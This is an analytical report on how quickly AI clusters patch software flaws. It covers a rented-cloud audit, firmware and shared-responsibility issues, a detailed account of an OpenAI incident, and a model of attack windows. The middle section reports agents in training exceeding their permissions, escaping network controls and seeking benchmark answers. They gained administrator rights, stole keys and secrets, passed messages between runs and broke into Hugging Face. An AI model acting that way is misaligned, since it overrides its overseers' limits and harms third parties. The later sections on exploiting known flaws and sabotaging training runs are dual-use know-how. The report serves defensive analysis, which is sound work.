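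A monthly update cycle doesn't explain a delay this long. A fix released at a random time waits 15 days on average for the next monthly update, and 30 at most. A provider on that cycle would have had eight chances to install version 1.17.8 before the audit began, and one that updated every three months would have had at least two. More likely, these providers had no record of which toolkit version their machines ran, or updated some components and forgot others.

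The worst cluster the auditors describe was a Kubernetes cluster that one provider shared among its customers. All the software installed on it, including the GPU Operator, was at least two years out of date. Together with mistakes in the network settings, this gave the auditors three possible ways to reach other customers. After an afternoon's work, they demonstrated one of these between two of their own accounts. Another customer on the cluster ran AI models for the public, so an attacker could have read its users' requests or altered the answers. Customers couldn't have replaced the old software themselves, because the provider controlled it for the whole cluster.

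A provider can also do well on one component and badly on another. One Bronze provider failed all four checks that the auditors show because its versions of CUDA, Docker, runc and network card firmware were outdated. Microsoft's Azure, a Gold provider, passed those four. Its Kubernetes cluster also passed the check for the container toolkit, but the GPU driver was below the minimum version on both that cluster and a Slurm cluster. This may be because a new driver needs more testing than a new toolkit, but two clusters are weak evidence. Since the minimum versions change daily, a failed check could mean that a cluster was a few days or a few months behind.

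### How quickly the providers made repairs

The auditors told every provider what they had found and gave each one 90 days before publication. All of them confirmed a repair in time, or the auditors verified it. The article gives times for only some of the repairs:

| Problem | Time to repair |
|---|---|
| Exposed information about customers, including banks and a national intelligence agency | Within a week, verified by the auditors |
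| Network settings that showed customers one another's servers, found in tests that ended in November 2025 | By the end of 2025, according to the provider |
| Shared Kubernetes cluster with software at least two years old | A few months, after several reminders |

The last case is the closest to a software update, because the provider fixed it mainly by installing a current version of one program. The network settings were a configuration mistake that the provider could correct without waiting for a software maker. The auditors don't report how long any provider took to replace the vulnerable toolkit.

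These times, like remediation latency, start when the auditors told the provider, so they leave out most of the exposure. A provider that updated the toolkit a week after a warning in April 2026 had a latency of seven days, but its servers had been exposed for nine months since the bulletin. For a known flaw, it is fairer to count from the date of the bulletin.

The providers were also under unusual pressure, because when one was slow to respond or hostile, the auditors contacted its current and prospective customers and its investors. Repairs would probably have taken longer without this pressure. Outsiders seldom have such an opportunity, since Together AI is the only neocloud the auditors know of that pays people to report flaws. The others offer at most a contact address.

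The audit doesn't show how common the problems are. Nanos and colleagues name some providers but don't report how many of the 25 failed each check, so "multiple providers" with the vulnerable toolkit could mean three or fifteen. Providers also chose which clusters to lend. Some may have prepared them carefully for a rating, while one said it had rushed the machines out before they were ready for customers. SemiAnalysis sells research about the companies it rates, so it benefits if readers think choosing a provider without advice is dangerous. Providers and customers can repeat the version checks with the free tool, which reduces that concern somewhat.

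The results also don't apply directly to a frontier developer. The audit covers rented clouds, mostly clusters that a provider set up for ordinary customers. A developer that runs its own software on whole servers may patch much faster, or more slowly because it has a long training run to protect. The audit does show that a released fix, a simple installation and a public warning aren't enough to get an update onto every server.

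### The computer inside the network card

Firmware fixes take longer still, partly because more companies are involved. The chip maker writes the corrected firmware. If the chip is part of a complete server, the server maker may have to test that firmware on its own server models and publish it in its own update. Dell and Supermicro, for example, issue their own notices about firmware and management controllers. The operator can install the firmware only after these steps, and may have to interrupt a running job to do so.

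In a hypothetical example, a chip maker takes 60 days to fix a flaw in a network card, and the server maker takes another 30 to test and publish the update. Installing it requires resetting the card, which would stop the training job, so the cloud company waits up to 30 days for the next planned stop. In total, the card stays exposed for up to 120 days.

The July 2025 network-card notice gives some idea of the work NVIDIA must do to release a fix. According to AhnLab, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23263 in six versions of the server software that operates its network cards, three for each of two packages. Each version needs its own tests before release. Operators can at least replace this software like a driver, because it runs on the server itself.

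NVIDIA's BlueField network cards have their own processors, memory and copy of Linux, and clouds use them to direct traffic and keep customers' networks apart. NVIDIA's reference design for GPU clusters includes them, so many neoclouds have thousands. Each card stores its software separately from the server's disk, so when a cloud company wipes a server and reinstalls its operating system, the card keeps what was on it before. That could be an old version with a known flaw or something a previous customer put there. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the cards' software and firmware whenever a server changes hands.

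Updating the cards between customers causes little disruption, since the server is idle anyway. But a developer may rent the same cluster for years. If the cloud company updates the cards only when a customer leaves, a card could go a whole two-year lease without an update. To update it sooner, the two companies would have to agree on stops during the lease.

By default, a BlueField card trusts the administrator of its server. A company that owns its servers can accept that, but on a rented bare-metal server the administrator is the customer, who could reach the system meant to keep customers apart and install new software on it. The auditors checked only a handful of providers for this and found at least one server with the connection open.

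NVIDIA also offers a stricter mode that blocks the server from reaching the card's controls. This mode may not protect against CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a management interface of BlueField and ConnectX (another family of NVIDIA network cards) that could let someone who already has high privileges on a server run their own code. It is unclear from the public notice whether the flaw involves the connection that the stricter mode closes, so operators can be sure they are protected only if they install the corrected firmware.

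### Who patches a rented server

Cloud companies and their customers divide the work of patching differently for each kind of rental. For virtual machines and managed clusters, AWS's response to CVE-2024-0132 left part of the work to customers. By 1 October 2024, six days after NVIDIA's bulletin, AWS had prepared new machine images with the fixed toolkit for three of its services, according to its *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024). It listed all three as requiring customers to act. A machine that was already running kept the old toolkit until the customer updated it or replaced it with one built from the new image.

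The usual division looks like this, though contracts vary:

| What needs the fix | Managed cluster | Rented virtual machines | Rented bare servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container toolkit and GPU driver | Cloud company prepares the fix; customer often has to start the update | Customer, often using the cloud company's new image | Customer |
| Linux kernel | As above, plus the cloud company for the physical server | Customer for the virtual machine, cloud company for the physical server | Customer |
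| Network-card firmware | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company if it locks the cards, otherwise either |
| Server management controller | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Network switches | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |

A developer that rents bare servers takes over the top two rows. This is an advantage if it has good engineers, because it no longer depends on a provider that checks for updates once a month. It could have installed version 1.17.8 of the toolkit on the day it came out. But it has to follow NVIDIA's bulletins itself. If only the cloud company belongs to the embargo programme, the developer may learn of a flaw after the cloud company does, even though the developer has to install the fix.

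The cloud company mostly has to patch the parts in the bottom three rows itself, especially if it follows good security practice. Nanos and colleagues advise providers never to let a customer reach a management controller, a network switch or the controls of a BlueField card, because the customer could use them against others. A provider that follows this advice also prevents the customer from patching those parts. The developer can't easily check whether they are patched either, because version checks from inside a server don't reach the controllers or switches. Even the auditors had to rely partly on interviews to check firmware.

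If a developer's AI finds a flaw in the firmware of a rented cluster, the developer therefore has to wait for the chip maker, the cloud company and possibly the server maker. A large customer can put a deadline for installing firmware fixes in the contract, along with the right to see which firmware versions its servers run. A developer that bought its own servers would not have to wait for a cloud company, but would still depend on the chip maker and possibly the server maker.

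## OpenAI's research cluster, May to July 2026

The auditors of the rented clouds could check which software the machines ran, but could seldom find out what the operators had known or why they had delayed fixes. OpenAI has published this information about one of its own clusters. In an August 2026 technical report, it describes how AI agents that it was training and testing used flaws in Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, to gain access they should not have had. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory as a package mirror so that the agents could install software without an internet connection. The agents reached the internet through it, and from 11 to 13 July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build working attacks, and were looking for the answers.

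The environment ran code that agents wrote while a model was being trained or tested, with each agent in its own container. Stopping it is much less disruptive than stopping a large pretraining run, where tens of thousands of GPUs work in lockstep, so most of the reasons for delay at Meta don't apply. But it ran untrusted code all day, which a pretraining cluster rarely does. The case is good evidence of how people decide whether to stop, but is of little use for estimating how long a kernel update takes in the middle of a large pretraining run.

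OpenAI wrote the account itself, and the security company CrowdStrike checked the main findings. Most of the dates reflect badly on OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; an internal team sees some of the unauthorised access | 0 |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory | 31 |
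| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that stopping the run is not required | 32 |
| 4 July | Artifactory goes down under the agents' activity | 39 |
| 5–6 July | Responders find the intrusion, rebuild the server and block the paths the agents had used | 40–41 |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog | 41 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | 42 |
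| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw that nobody knew of | 43 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| 19 July | Another alert; agents take over a worker machine through a public kernel flaw; responders start stopping the tests | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the test everywhere, cuts off Artifactory and begins rebuilding the cluster | 55 |
| 27 July | JFrog announces fixes | 62 |
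| 12 August | JFrog publishes another flaw that the agents had used | 78 |

### Which fix belongs to which flaw

The agents used at least five flaws from 26 June onwards, and OpenAI gives CVE numbers for only two. For two more, an entry in JFrog's list of security advisories fits the description. The flaw that restored internet access on 8 July could be any of several on the list. JFrog announced on 27 July that it had fixed the flaws behind the unintended internet access, so that date applies to this flaw whichever entry it is.

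| What the flaw put at risk | First used | OpenAI told JFrog | Fix announced | Days from first use to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on Artifactory (probably CVE-2026-65616) | 26 June | 6 July | 27 July | 31 |
| The block on internet access | 8 July | Probably 19–27 July | 27 July | 19 |
| Trusted packages, which an attacker could replace (CVE-2026-66384) | 9 July | Probably 19 July or later | 12 August | 34 |
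| The Artifactory server, on which an attacker could run programs (probably CVE-2026-65617) | 13 July | Probably 19–27 July | 27 July | 14 |
| The worker machine underneath (Linux kernel, CVE-2026-53362) | 19 July | Not a JFrog flaw | Public since 4 July | The fix came first |

JFrog issued a public notice 21 days after OpenAI's first report. The fix is in version 7.146.27, so JFrog may have finished it earlier. *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (Paganini, 2026) lists nine other flaws that JFrog fixed in versions 7.146.34 and 7.161.15. For the flaws that OpenAI discovered after the alert of 19 July, JFrog needed at most 8 to 24 days. These times are much shorter than the 109 days Mosk found for large software makers, though few makers have such a strong reason to hurry.

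JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running a fully patched system "less than two days after the first security event". OpenAI's dates don't support that for any event before 19 July, because the server it rebuilt on 6 July still had flaws that the agents used two days later. Counted from 19 July, the claim could be true if JFrog gave OpenAI the new versions privately, which is possible because the two companies tested patches together. But OpenAI's report doesn't mention early delivery. It describes mitigations, which were cutting Artifactory off from the agents' environment on 20 July and later removing it from there. The same JFrog post calls a vendor that sits on a zero-day for weeks a gift to attackers, yet three weeks passed before other customers heard of the first flaw.

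OpenAI then used its own models to look for flaws in Artifactory, and announced on 28 July that it had reported more of them (OpenAI, 2026). JFrog's list gained two entries in the two years before 27 July and 43 between then and 28 August. The list doesn't name who found each flaw, so the number OpenAI found is unknown. OpenAI found at least one, since Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026) credits Khai Tran of OpenAI. It also shows that JFrog reserved the CVE number on 23 July and published the flaw 20 days later.

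Other operators on the 7.161 line who wanted every fix in those 43 entries had to install a new version after each of the notices of 27 July, 12 August, 25 August and 28 August. Operators can combine fixes in one stop only if the maker releases them together. The last notice covered the worst flaw, a critical one that could let anyone able to reach the server gain administrator rights without logging in. An operator who had installed the three earlier releases on the day of each notice was still exposed to it.

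According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, customers who run their own copy now have to log in to get new versions. A release of 26 October fixes several serious flaws whose details JFrog is withholding to protect customers who haven't upgraded. This makes it harder for an attacker to learn from a patch, as Trend Micro did with NVIDIA's toolkit, but it also gives operators less information for deciding how urgent an upgrade is. A version from 5 September disables remote installation of plugins by default. Plugins were one way the agents had kept their access to OpenAI's server in June, and responders found the plugins about two months before this change.

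### A public kernel flaw, still open after 15 days

CVE-2026-53362 lets someone who can already run programs on a Linux machine take control of it. SIRP's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) gives 4 July as the publication date and describes the flaw as already resolved in the kernel. AhnLab's *Linux Kernel Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53362)* lists fixed versions for five lines of the kernel. On 19 July, the machine hosting OpenAI's Artifactory still had a vulnerable kernel, and a working attack program was already available for the agents to adapt.

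OpenAI took at least 15 days to fix the flaw, counting from the public notice, which is the fairest starting point for a known flaw. The exact time is unknown because OpenAI doesn't say when the last machine in the rebuilt cluster got the corrected kernel.

OpenAI wasn't slow by ordinary standards. Cloudflare's normal reboots take four weeks to reach every server, and in 2025 the median organisation needed 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using. Some of the 15 days may not have been OpenAI's fault. The machine was part of a cloud company's managed Kubernetes service, where the provider usually supplies the kernel, and Red Hat's customers waited 33 days for a patched version after the fix for Copy Fail entered the main kernel. If no patched version existed for this machine by 19 July, the machine was still in the vendor stage.

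OpenAI could instead have built its own kernel from the public source, or looked for a part of the kernel to switch off, as operators did for Copy Fail. The machine ran a package server, not a lockstep training job, so rebooting it would have interrupted little. It had just been rebuilt, on 6 July, but that was two days after publication, probably too early to include a patched kernel.

SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* shows that CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 27 August, 39 days after OpenAI's agents had used it and one day after OpenAI's report came out. CISA set a deadline of 30 August, according to AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), which allowed three days, compared with two weeks for Copy Fail. An operator that reboots outside its normal schedule only for flaws on CISA's list would have rebooted too late to stop the agents.

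### Where the 55 days went

From the first unauthorised internet access to containment, the incident lasted 55 days. OpenAI's dates divide it as follows:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 | A team had seen unauthorised access, but no incident response followed |
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 | Responders had an alert and let the test continue |
| 5 to 6 July | 1 | Repair |
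| 6 to 8 July | 2 | The known paths were closed |
| 8 to 19 July | 11 | Agents used new flaws and nobody noticed |
| 19 to 20 July | 1 | Containment |

For 40 of the 55 days, somebody at OpenAI had seen signs of the problem and the company had not acted on them. Remediation latency, as this reference defines it, excludes nearly all of that time. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt server online at 01:16 the next morning, with the flaw behind the administrator rights blocked. The latency for that flaw was under six hours, measured from when responders understood the problem.

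The biggest cause of the delay was that people who saw the signs did not realise how serious they were. On 27 June, staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using Artifactory to move around the network. This may have looked normal, because agents taking a hacking test produce suspicious traffic all the time. Even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know that agents in separate runs were passing information to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasises these missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

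It is harder to prove that a wish to keep work running played a part. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June, or for resuming the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, one day after it reported the flaw. Both decisions kept a test going that OpenAI could have postponed with little disruption. If OpenAI had waited for JFrog's notice before resuming the evaluations, they would have been paused for 20 days, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which began four days after they resumed, would almost certainly not have happened. Resuming was still defensible given what the responders knew. They had blocked the flaw, revoked the agents' credentials and limited the requests the agents could make to Artifactory, and three early attempts to get out through the new server failed.

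Those repairs covered only the routes that OpenAI had found. The agents reached an outside website again about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. JFrog, which watched OpenAI present the incident at a security conference, puts the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU-hours, or about $9 million at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for Meta. Closing one route delays a search on that scale only a little. OpenAI had models capable of the same search, but its report describes using them to look for flaws in its own critical infrastructure only after 20 July. If it had done so on 6 July, before letting the agents back in, it might have found the next flaw before they did.

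On 13 July the agents stole a key that Artifactory uses to recognise administrators. Six days later, agents running on another internal model found material left over from that theft and made themselves administrators again. Patching the original flaw would not have stopped them, because a stolen key keeps working until someone replaces it.

Leaving a flaw open during training can also teach a model to look for flaws, a problem that an ordinary company doesn't have, and the model keeps that habit after the patch. The research model behind most of the intrusion was trained partly during the weeks when the unauthorised access was open. OpenAI found that the model probed its surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs that produced it, and sometimes received a reward when this worked.

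Dependence on JFrog, by contrast, accounts for very little of the 55 days. OpenAI blocked the first flaw without waiting for the official fix, and JFrog could not fix the later ones until someone reported them. Vendor delay would have mattered more if OpenAI had needed to keep Artifactory running for its agents after 20 July. Because the kernel patch was not installed, the agents spread further inside OpenAI, but this played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was over by then.

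### What the full response cost

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and at 15:59 they took over the worker machine. Patching the kernel sooner would have prevented the takeover, and stopping the runs within an hour of the alert would have prevented both the takeover and the reading of the secrets.

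Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, temporarily cut all of the environment's workloads off from outside networks, and required each workload to run in a small virtual machine. It wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and started to rebuild the cluster, its database and its storage.

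Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload using the family of research models and locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and inference for the model at issue and for models derived from it. On 29 July it found that it had missed one checkpoint of the family, which was still in use, and shut that down too.

OpenAI also slowed work on newer models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. When the technical report came out on 26 August, the company was still pausing some model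 work and delaying the release of Astra, its next model.

OpenAI hasn't published what any of this cost. If the two-week pause had left 100,000 GPUs idle at $3 an hour each, it would have cost about $101 million, compared with $1.8 million for the six-hour stop in the earlier example. The real figure is probably lower, since OpenAI could put at least some of the GPUs to other uses. OpenAI also spent much of the pause adding safeguards that it might have needed anyway. But stopping one evaluation on 27 June would have cost a tiny fraction of either amount.

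### What OpenAI changed

The plan in the technical report relies more on limiting what an attacker gains from a flaw than on fixing flaws quickly. OpenAI is designing its research clusters on the assumption that any single machine or service may be compromised, including through an unknown flaw. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine behind two separate sets of network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services such as Artifactory so that none of them offers a way around those controls. If this works, an unpatched kernel on one machine will expose much less, and the operator can take longer to update it.

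OpenAI now has monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions during training and tests, with the aim of notifying staff of anything worrying within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This new rule reverses the decision of 27 June, when a responder had to see a reason to stop. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had already studied the incident closely when it made this claim.

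Under the plan, OpenAI will also regularly search its research clusters with its own models to find flaws before an attacker does. The plan includes tools to halt every test of a given kind at once, but it sets no deadline for installing a released patch. If the models find flaws faster than staff install fixes, OpenAI could end up with more known, unfixed flaws, as the maintainers in Project Glasswing did. The network controls would then have to prevent those flaws from being exploited until staff fixed them.

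According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

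## Whether a trailing attacker can use flaws the leader already knows

The intruders in OpenAI's cluster were its own agents, which were already running inside it. The debate about sabotage concerns an outsider, a rival with weaker AI who wants to break into the leader's cluster. Such a rival may not need to be good at finding flaws. If the leader's AI finds them and the leader then takes weeks to fix them, the rival only has to learn about them in time. This argument rests on four premises:

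1. The leader finds a flaw in its own cluster before the rival knows of it.
2. The repair takes time, R, which is the remediation latency.
3. The rival learns of the flaw before R ends.
4. The rival can reach a machine in the cluster that still has the flaw.

### How long the window stays open

A simple formula combines these times for each flaw separately. It doesn't come from any of the works discussed here. Day 0 is the day the leader learns of the flaw.

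window = R − min(G, F + d) − E, or zero if the result is negative

- G is the time until the rival finds the flaw by itself.
- F is the day on which somebody publishes a fix.
- d is the time the rival needs to understand the flaw from the fix.
- E is the time the rival needs to build an attack and deliver it to the cluster.

The rival learns of the flaw by the quicker of two routes, so the formula uses the smaller of G and F + d. The rival then needs another E days, and the window is the time left before day R.

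Suppose the leader reports a flaw in the GPU driver. The driver's maker publishes a fix on day 21, and the last server in the cluster gets it on day 60. The rival's AI would have found the flaw on its own on day 120, but by studying the fix, the rival understands the flaw on day 23 and is ready to attack on day 28. That leaves a window of 32 days before the last server is fixed. The table shows how the window changes when one or two of these times are different.

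| Case | G | F | d | E | R | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fix, slow installation | 120 | 21 | 2 | 5 | 60 | 32 days |
| A mitigation protects every server on day 1 | 120 | 21 | 2 | 5 | 1 | None |
| Nobody publishes a fix before day 60 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 5 | 60 | None |
| The rival's AI is four times as fast | 30 | 21 | 2 | 5 | 60 | 32 days |
| The rival's AI is four times as fast and nobody publishes before day 60 | 30 | 60 | 2 | 5 | 60 | 25 days |
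| The maker needs 45 days, and installation takes as long as before | 120 | 45 | 2 | 5 | 84 | 32 days |
| The last server gets the fix a week after publication | 120 | 21 | 2 | 5 | 28 | None |

A published fix can therefore matter more than the quality of the rival's AI. In the example, making that AI four times as fast changes nothing, because the rival still learns of the flaw from the fix. A faster AI helps the rival only while the flaw is private.

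When the fix comes first, the formula shortens to (R − F) − d − E, where R − F is the time the operator takes to install the fix after publication. The vendor's speed therefore does not affect the result. The leader closes the window by getting the fix onto every server within d + E days of publication, which is seven days in the example. An embargo helps by shortening R − F.

The leader controls F only for its own code. A vendor has other customers to protect and will publish when it is ready, as JFrog did 21 days after OpenAI's first report. A fix to open-source software is visible as soon as the maintainers add it to the public code, which for Copy Fail was more than a month before Red Hat's customers had a patched kernel. A leader could write its own kernel fix, install it on all its machines and only then send it to the maintainers, so that R ends before F. But everyone else would stay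 exposed for longer, including the cloud companies and suppliers the leader depends on.

### Whether the rival finds the flaw anyway

The 120 days for G are the short end of a recent estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack alone, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A full run in a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

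This lag is at best a rough guide to G, and it applies only to flaws that the leader's newest model can find and older models can't. A rival with a model from last winter may find the other flaws today, and a state may have better models than the public ones. But AISI counts from public release, and developers use their models internally before that, so the leader's real head start is longer. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

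Older research measured more directly how often two parties find the same flaw. The question mattered to the US government, which has to decide whether to report the flaws it knows of or keep them for spying. The RAND Corporation had access to about 200 zero-days, 40% of which had never become public, according to Threatpost. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND's 2017 report by Ablon and Bogart, estimated that others discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year and 40% within 14 years, according to CyberScoop. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a government weighing the matter in good faith would rarely report one.

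*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates among more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Two different parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws overall, 10.8% of those in Chrome and 21.9% of those in Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. These figures are from a corrected version, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by removing some duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing or from one person reporting twice.

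The two studies measured different things. RAND's figure is probably too low, because a finder who keeps quiet leaves no trace. People who hunt for rewards tend to look for the same kinds of flaw in the same software, which makes collisions more likely in Herr and colleagues' data. But those data also miss some later discoveries, since hardly anyone reports a flaw after a patch has removed it.

The difference matters a lot to a leader whose AI finds many flaws. Suppose it has found 100, all private, and each takes 60 days to repair. A rival who needs five days to attack has to find one of them within the first 55 days.

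| Assumption | Flaws out of 100 that someone else finds in time |
|---|---|
| RAND's 5.7% a year, at a steady rate | About 1 |
| The same, with AI making the search ten times as fast | 8 or 9 |
| The Chrome rate, with 60% of rediscoveries in the first month | At least 6 |

Even at RAND's rate, the chance that somebody finds at least one of the 100 is about 59%, if the discoveries are independent. That figure overstates the danger from any particular rival, since "somebody" includes honest researchers. It may understate the danger from AI, because models from different companies are trained on much the same public code and reports and probably find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds's remark that flaws found by AI are practically never secret rests on this idea. Neither study from 2017 can test it, but two teams can find an old flaw at almost the same time. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish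 company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL for years, within days of each other.

The rival may also have known of the flaw first, which would make the argument's first premise false. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, object to treating a 20-year-old flaw as a new discovery just because nobody had patched it. Governments, brokers and private laboratories have searched the same old code for decades without announcing what they find, and some sell it. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, far less than the $648 million cost of the training run in the earlier example.

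For a rival who already knows about the flaw, G is zero and the window is R − E, or 55 days in the example. This is in addition to any time the rival had access before the leader found the flaw. The leader's discovery can only help here, because without it the window would never close.

### From a published fix to an attack

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses two attacks from 2017 as examples of slow patching, and they show how long d and E used to be. Microsoft patched the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack about a month before anyone published a demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, and about two months before the attack. At Equifax, a credit reporting agency, staff patched nearly everything within days of a public warning on 6 March 2017 but missed one old web application. The attack on that application began on 13 May, 68 days after the warning,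 and continued until Equifax shut the application down on 30 July.

In both cases, d + E was about two months. The operator in the driver example, who takes 39 days to install a published fix, would have been safe from attackers that slow. If d + E is a week, the same 39-day delay leaves the operator exposed for 32 days.

Murphy and Stone think AI has already caused most of that change. A security researcher had GPT-4 study the patches for a flaw in networking software and write a working attack. One of the two authors produced attacks on several serious flaws within hours while building a test for AI models, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public descriptions of the flaws and the history of changes to the code. That model dates from 2024, so the result probably understates what attackers can do now.

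These are single cases, though, and the researchers chose the flaws and used test systems. Murphy and Stone also cite RAND's finding that experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an attack program. If E is 21 days instead of five, the window in the example shrinks from 32 days to 16.

Pesoli and colleagues quote the security company VulnCheck, which found evidence in 2025 of first attacks on 884 known flaws. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them, or about 256, on or before the day the CVE was published. In many of these cases the attackers must have had the flaw already, so G came before F. In others the fix may have been public for weeks before the CVE, as with Copy Fail, where the kernel project published the CVE 21 days after adding the fix. Such cases don't show how quickly attackers learn from a publication, so we can infer little about d from this percentage. But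 the figure does show that an operator who starts counting on the day of the CVE will often be late.

The 884 are also a small minority. Pesoli and colleagues cite another VulnCheck report in which only about 1% of the CVEs from 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of that year. Mosk compared firms in Project Glasswing and likewise found no sign that more published flaws meant more exploited ones. Most attackers, however, can pick the easiest victims. A state that wants to stop a particular training run has to use whatever flaws that cluster has, and would presumably spend time on flaws that criminals ignore.

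Open models may still be too weak to turn a known flaw into an attack. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given each flaw and has to build an attack from it, as a rival would after learning of the flaw. The strongest models managed to run their own code on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the easier steps.

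This is better news for the leader than the lag of 4 to 7 months, but browsers are among the hardest targets, and a rival state has human experts to do what the model can't. Often somebody has already written a working attack program. Theori published one together with Copy Fail, and one was available for the kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used. VulnCheck counted more than 14,000 attack programs for just over 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, though it complained that many AI-written ones make risk harder to assess. When a good attack program exists, d is zero and E is mostly the time it takes to reach the target.

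Attackers can also use a fix to work out where else to look. Murphy and Stone cite SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. In 2025 Microsoft announced a patch for a flaw that it didn't believe anyone was using. Days later, Chinese state hackers were attacking a similar flaw that the patch didn't cover. Another example is NVIDIA's incomplete first fix for its container toolkit. R for the neighbouring flaw starts only when the operator learns of it. A leader could reduce this risk by having its AI search the surrounding code before reporting anything.

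Attackers may also learn of a flaw before the security notice is published. Murphy and Stone expect attackers with a large budget for AI to read every change to open-source projects as it appears and to recognise unlabelled security fixes. For such an attacker, F for the NVIDIA flaw of July 2025 was the day version 1.17.8 came out, about a month before the bulletin.

### Getting into the cluster

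Everything so far assumes that the rival can reach the flaw. A flaw in a training server's kernel is useless to a rival who can't run a program on that server. In an isolated cluster, the servers have no direct connection to the internet. Outside software comes in through a package mirror, staff log in through a few controlled machines, and the cloud company manages the hardware over a separate network.

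So a single open flaw is seldom enough. To sabotage a training run, the rival would have to do something like the following:

- Take over a machine that has some contact with the outside, such as the package mirror or an employee's laptop.
- Get from there to the training servers.
- Gain control of enough servers, or of a system they share, such as storage.
- Do damage that the developer can't undo by restarting.

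The last step is hard. Crashing a server delays the leader by about ten minutes on a large cluster at Meta, where servers often crash anyway. To set a run back by weeks, the rival would have to destroy the saved checkpoints too, or corrupt the training so subtly that nobody notices until the good checkpoints are gone. Murphy and Stone mention Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as an attack that needed several flaws. OpenAI's agents used at least five flaws.

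A rival is much less likely to be able to attack if it needs open flaws in several layers at once. If an attack needs one flaw in each of three layers, and each layer has a usable flaw on 32 of every 180 days (18% of the time), then all three are open on about two days a year, provided the windows are independent. Often they aren't. An operator who saves up fixes for one big stop leaves all three layers open until the same date, and if the windows coincide completely, the attack is possible on 65 days a year. Combining updates is still the sensible way to protect a training run, but it gives an attacker who needs several flaws more days when all of them are available.

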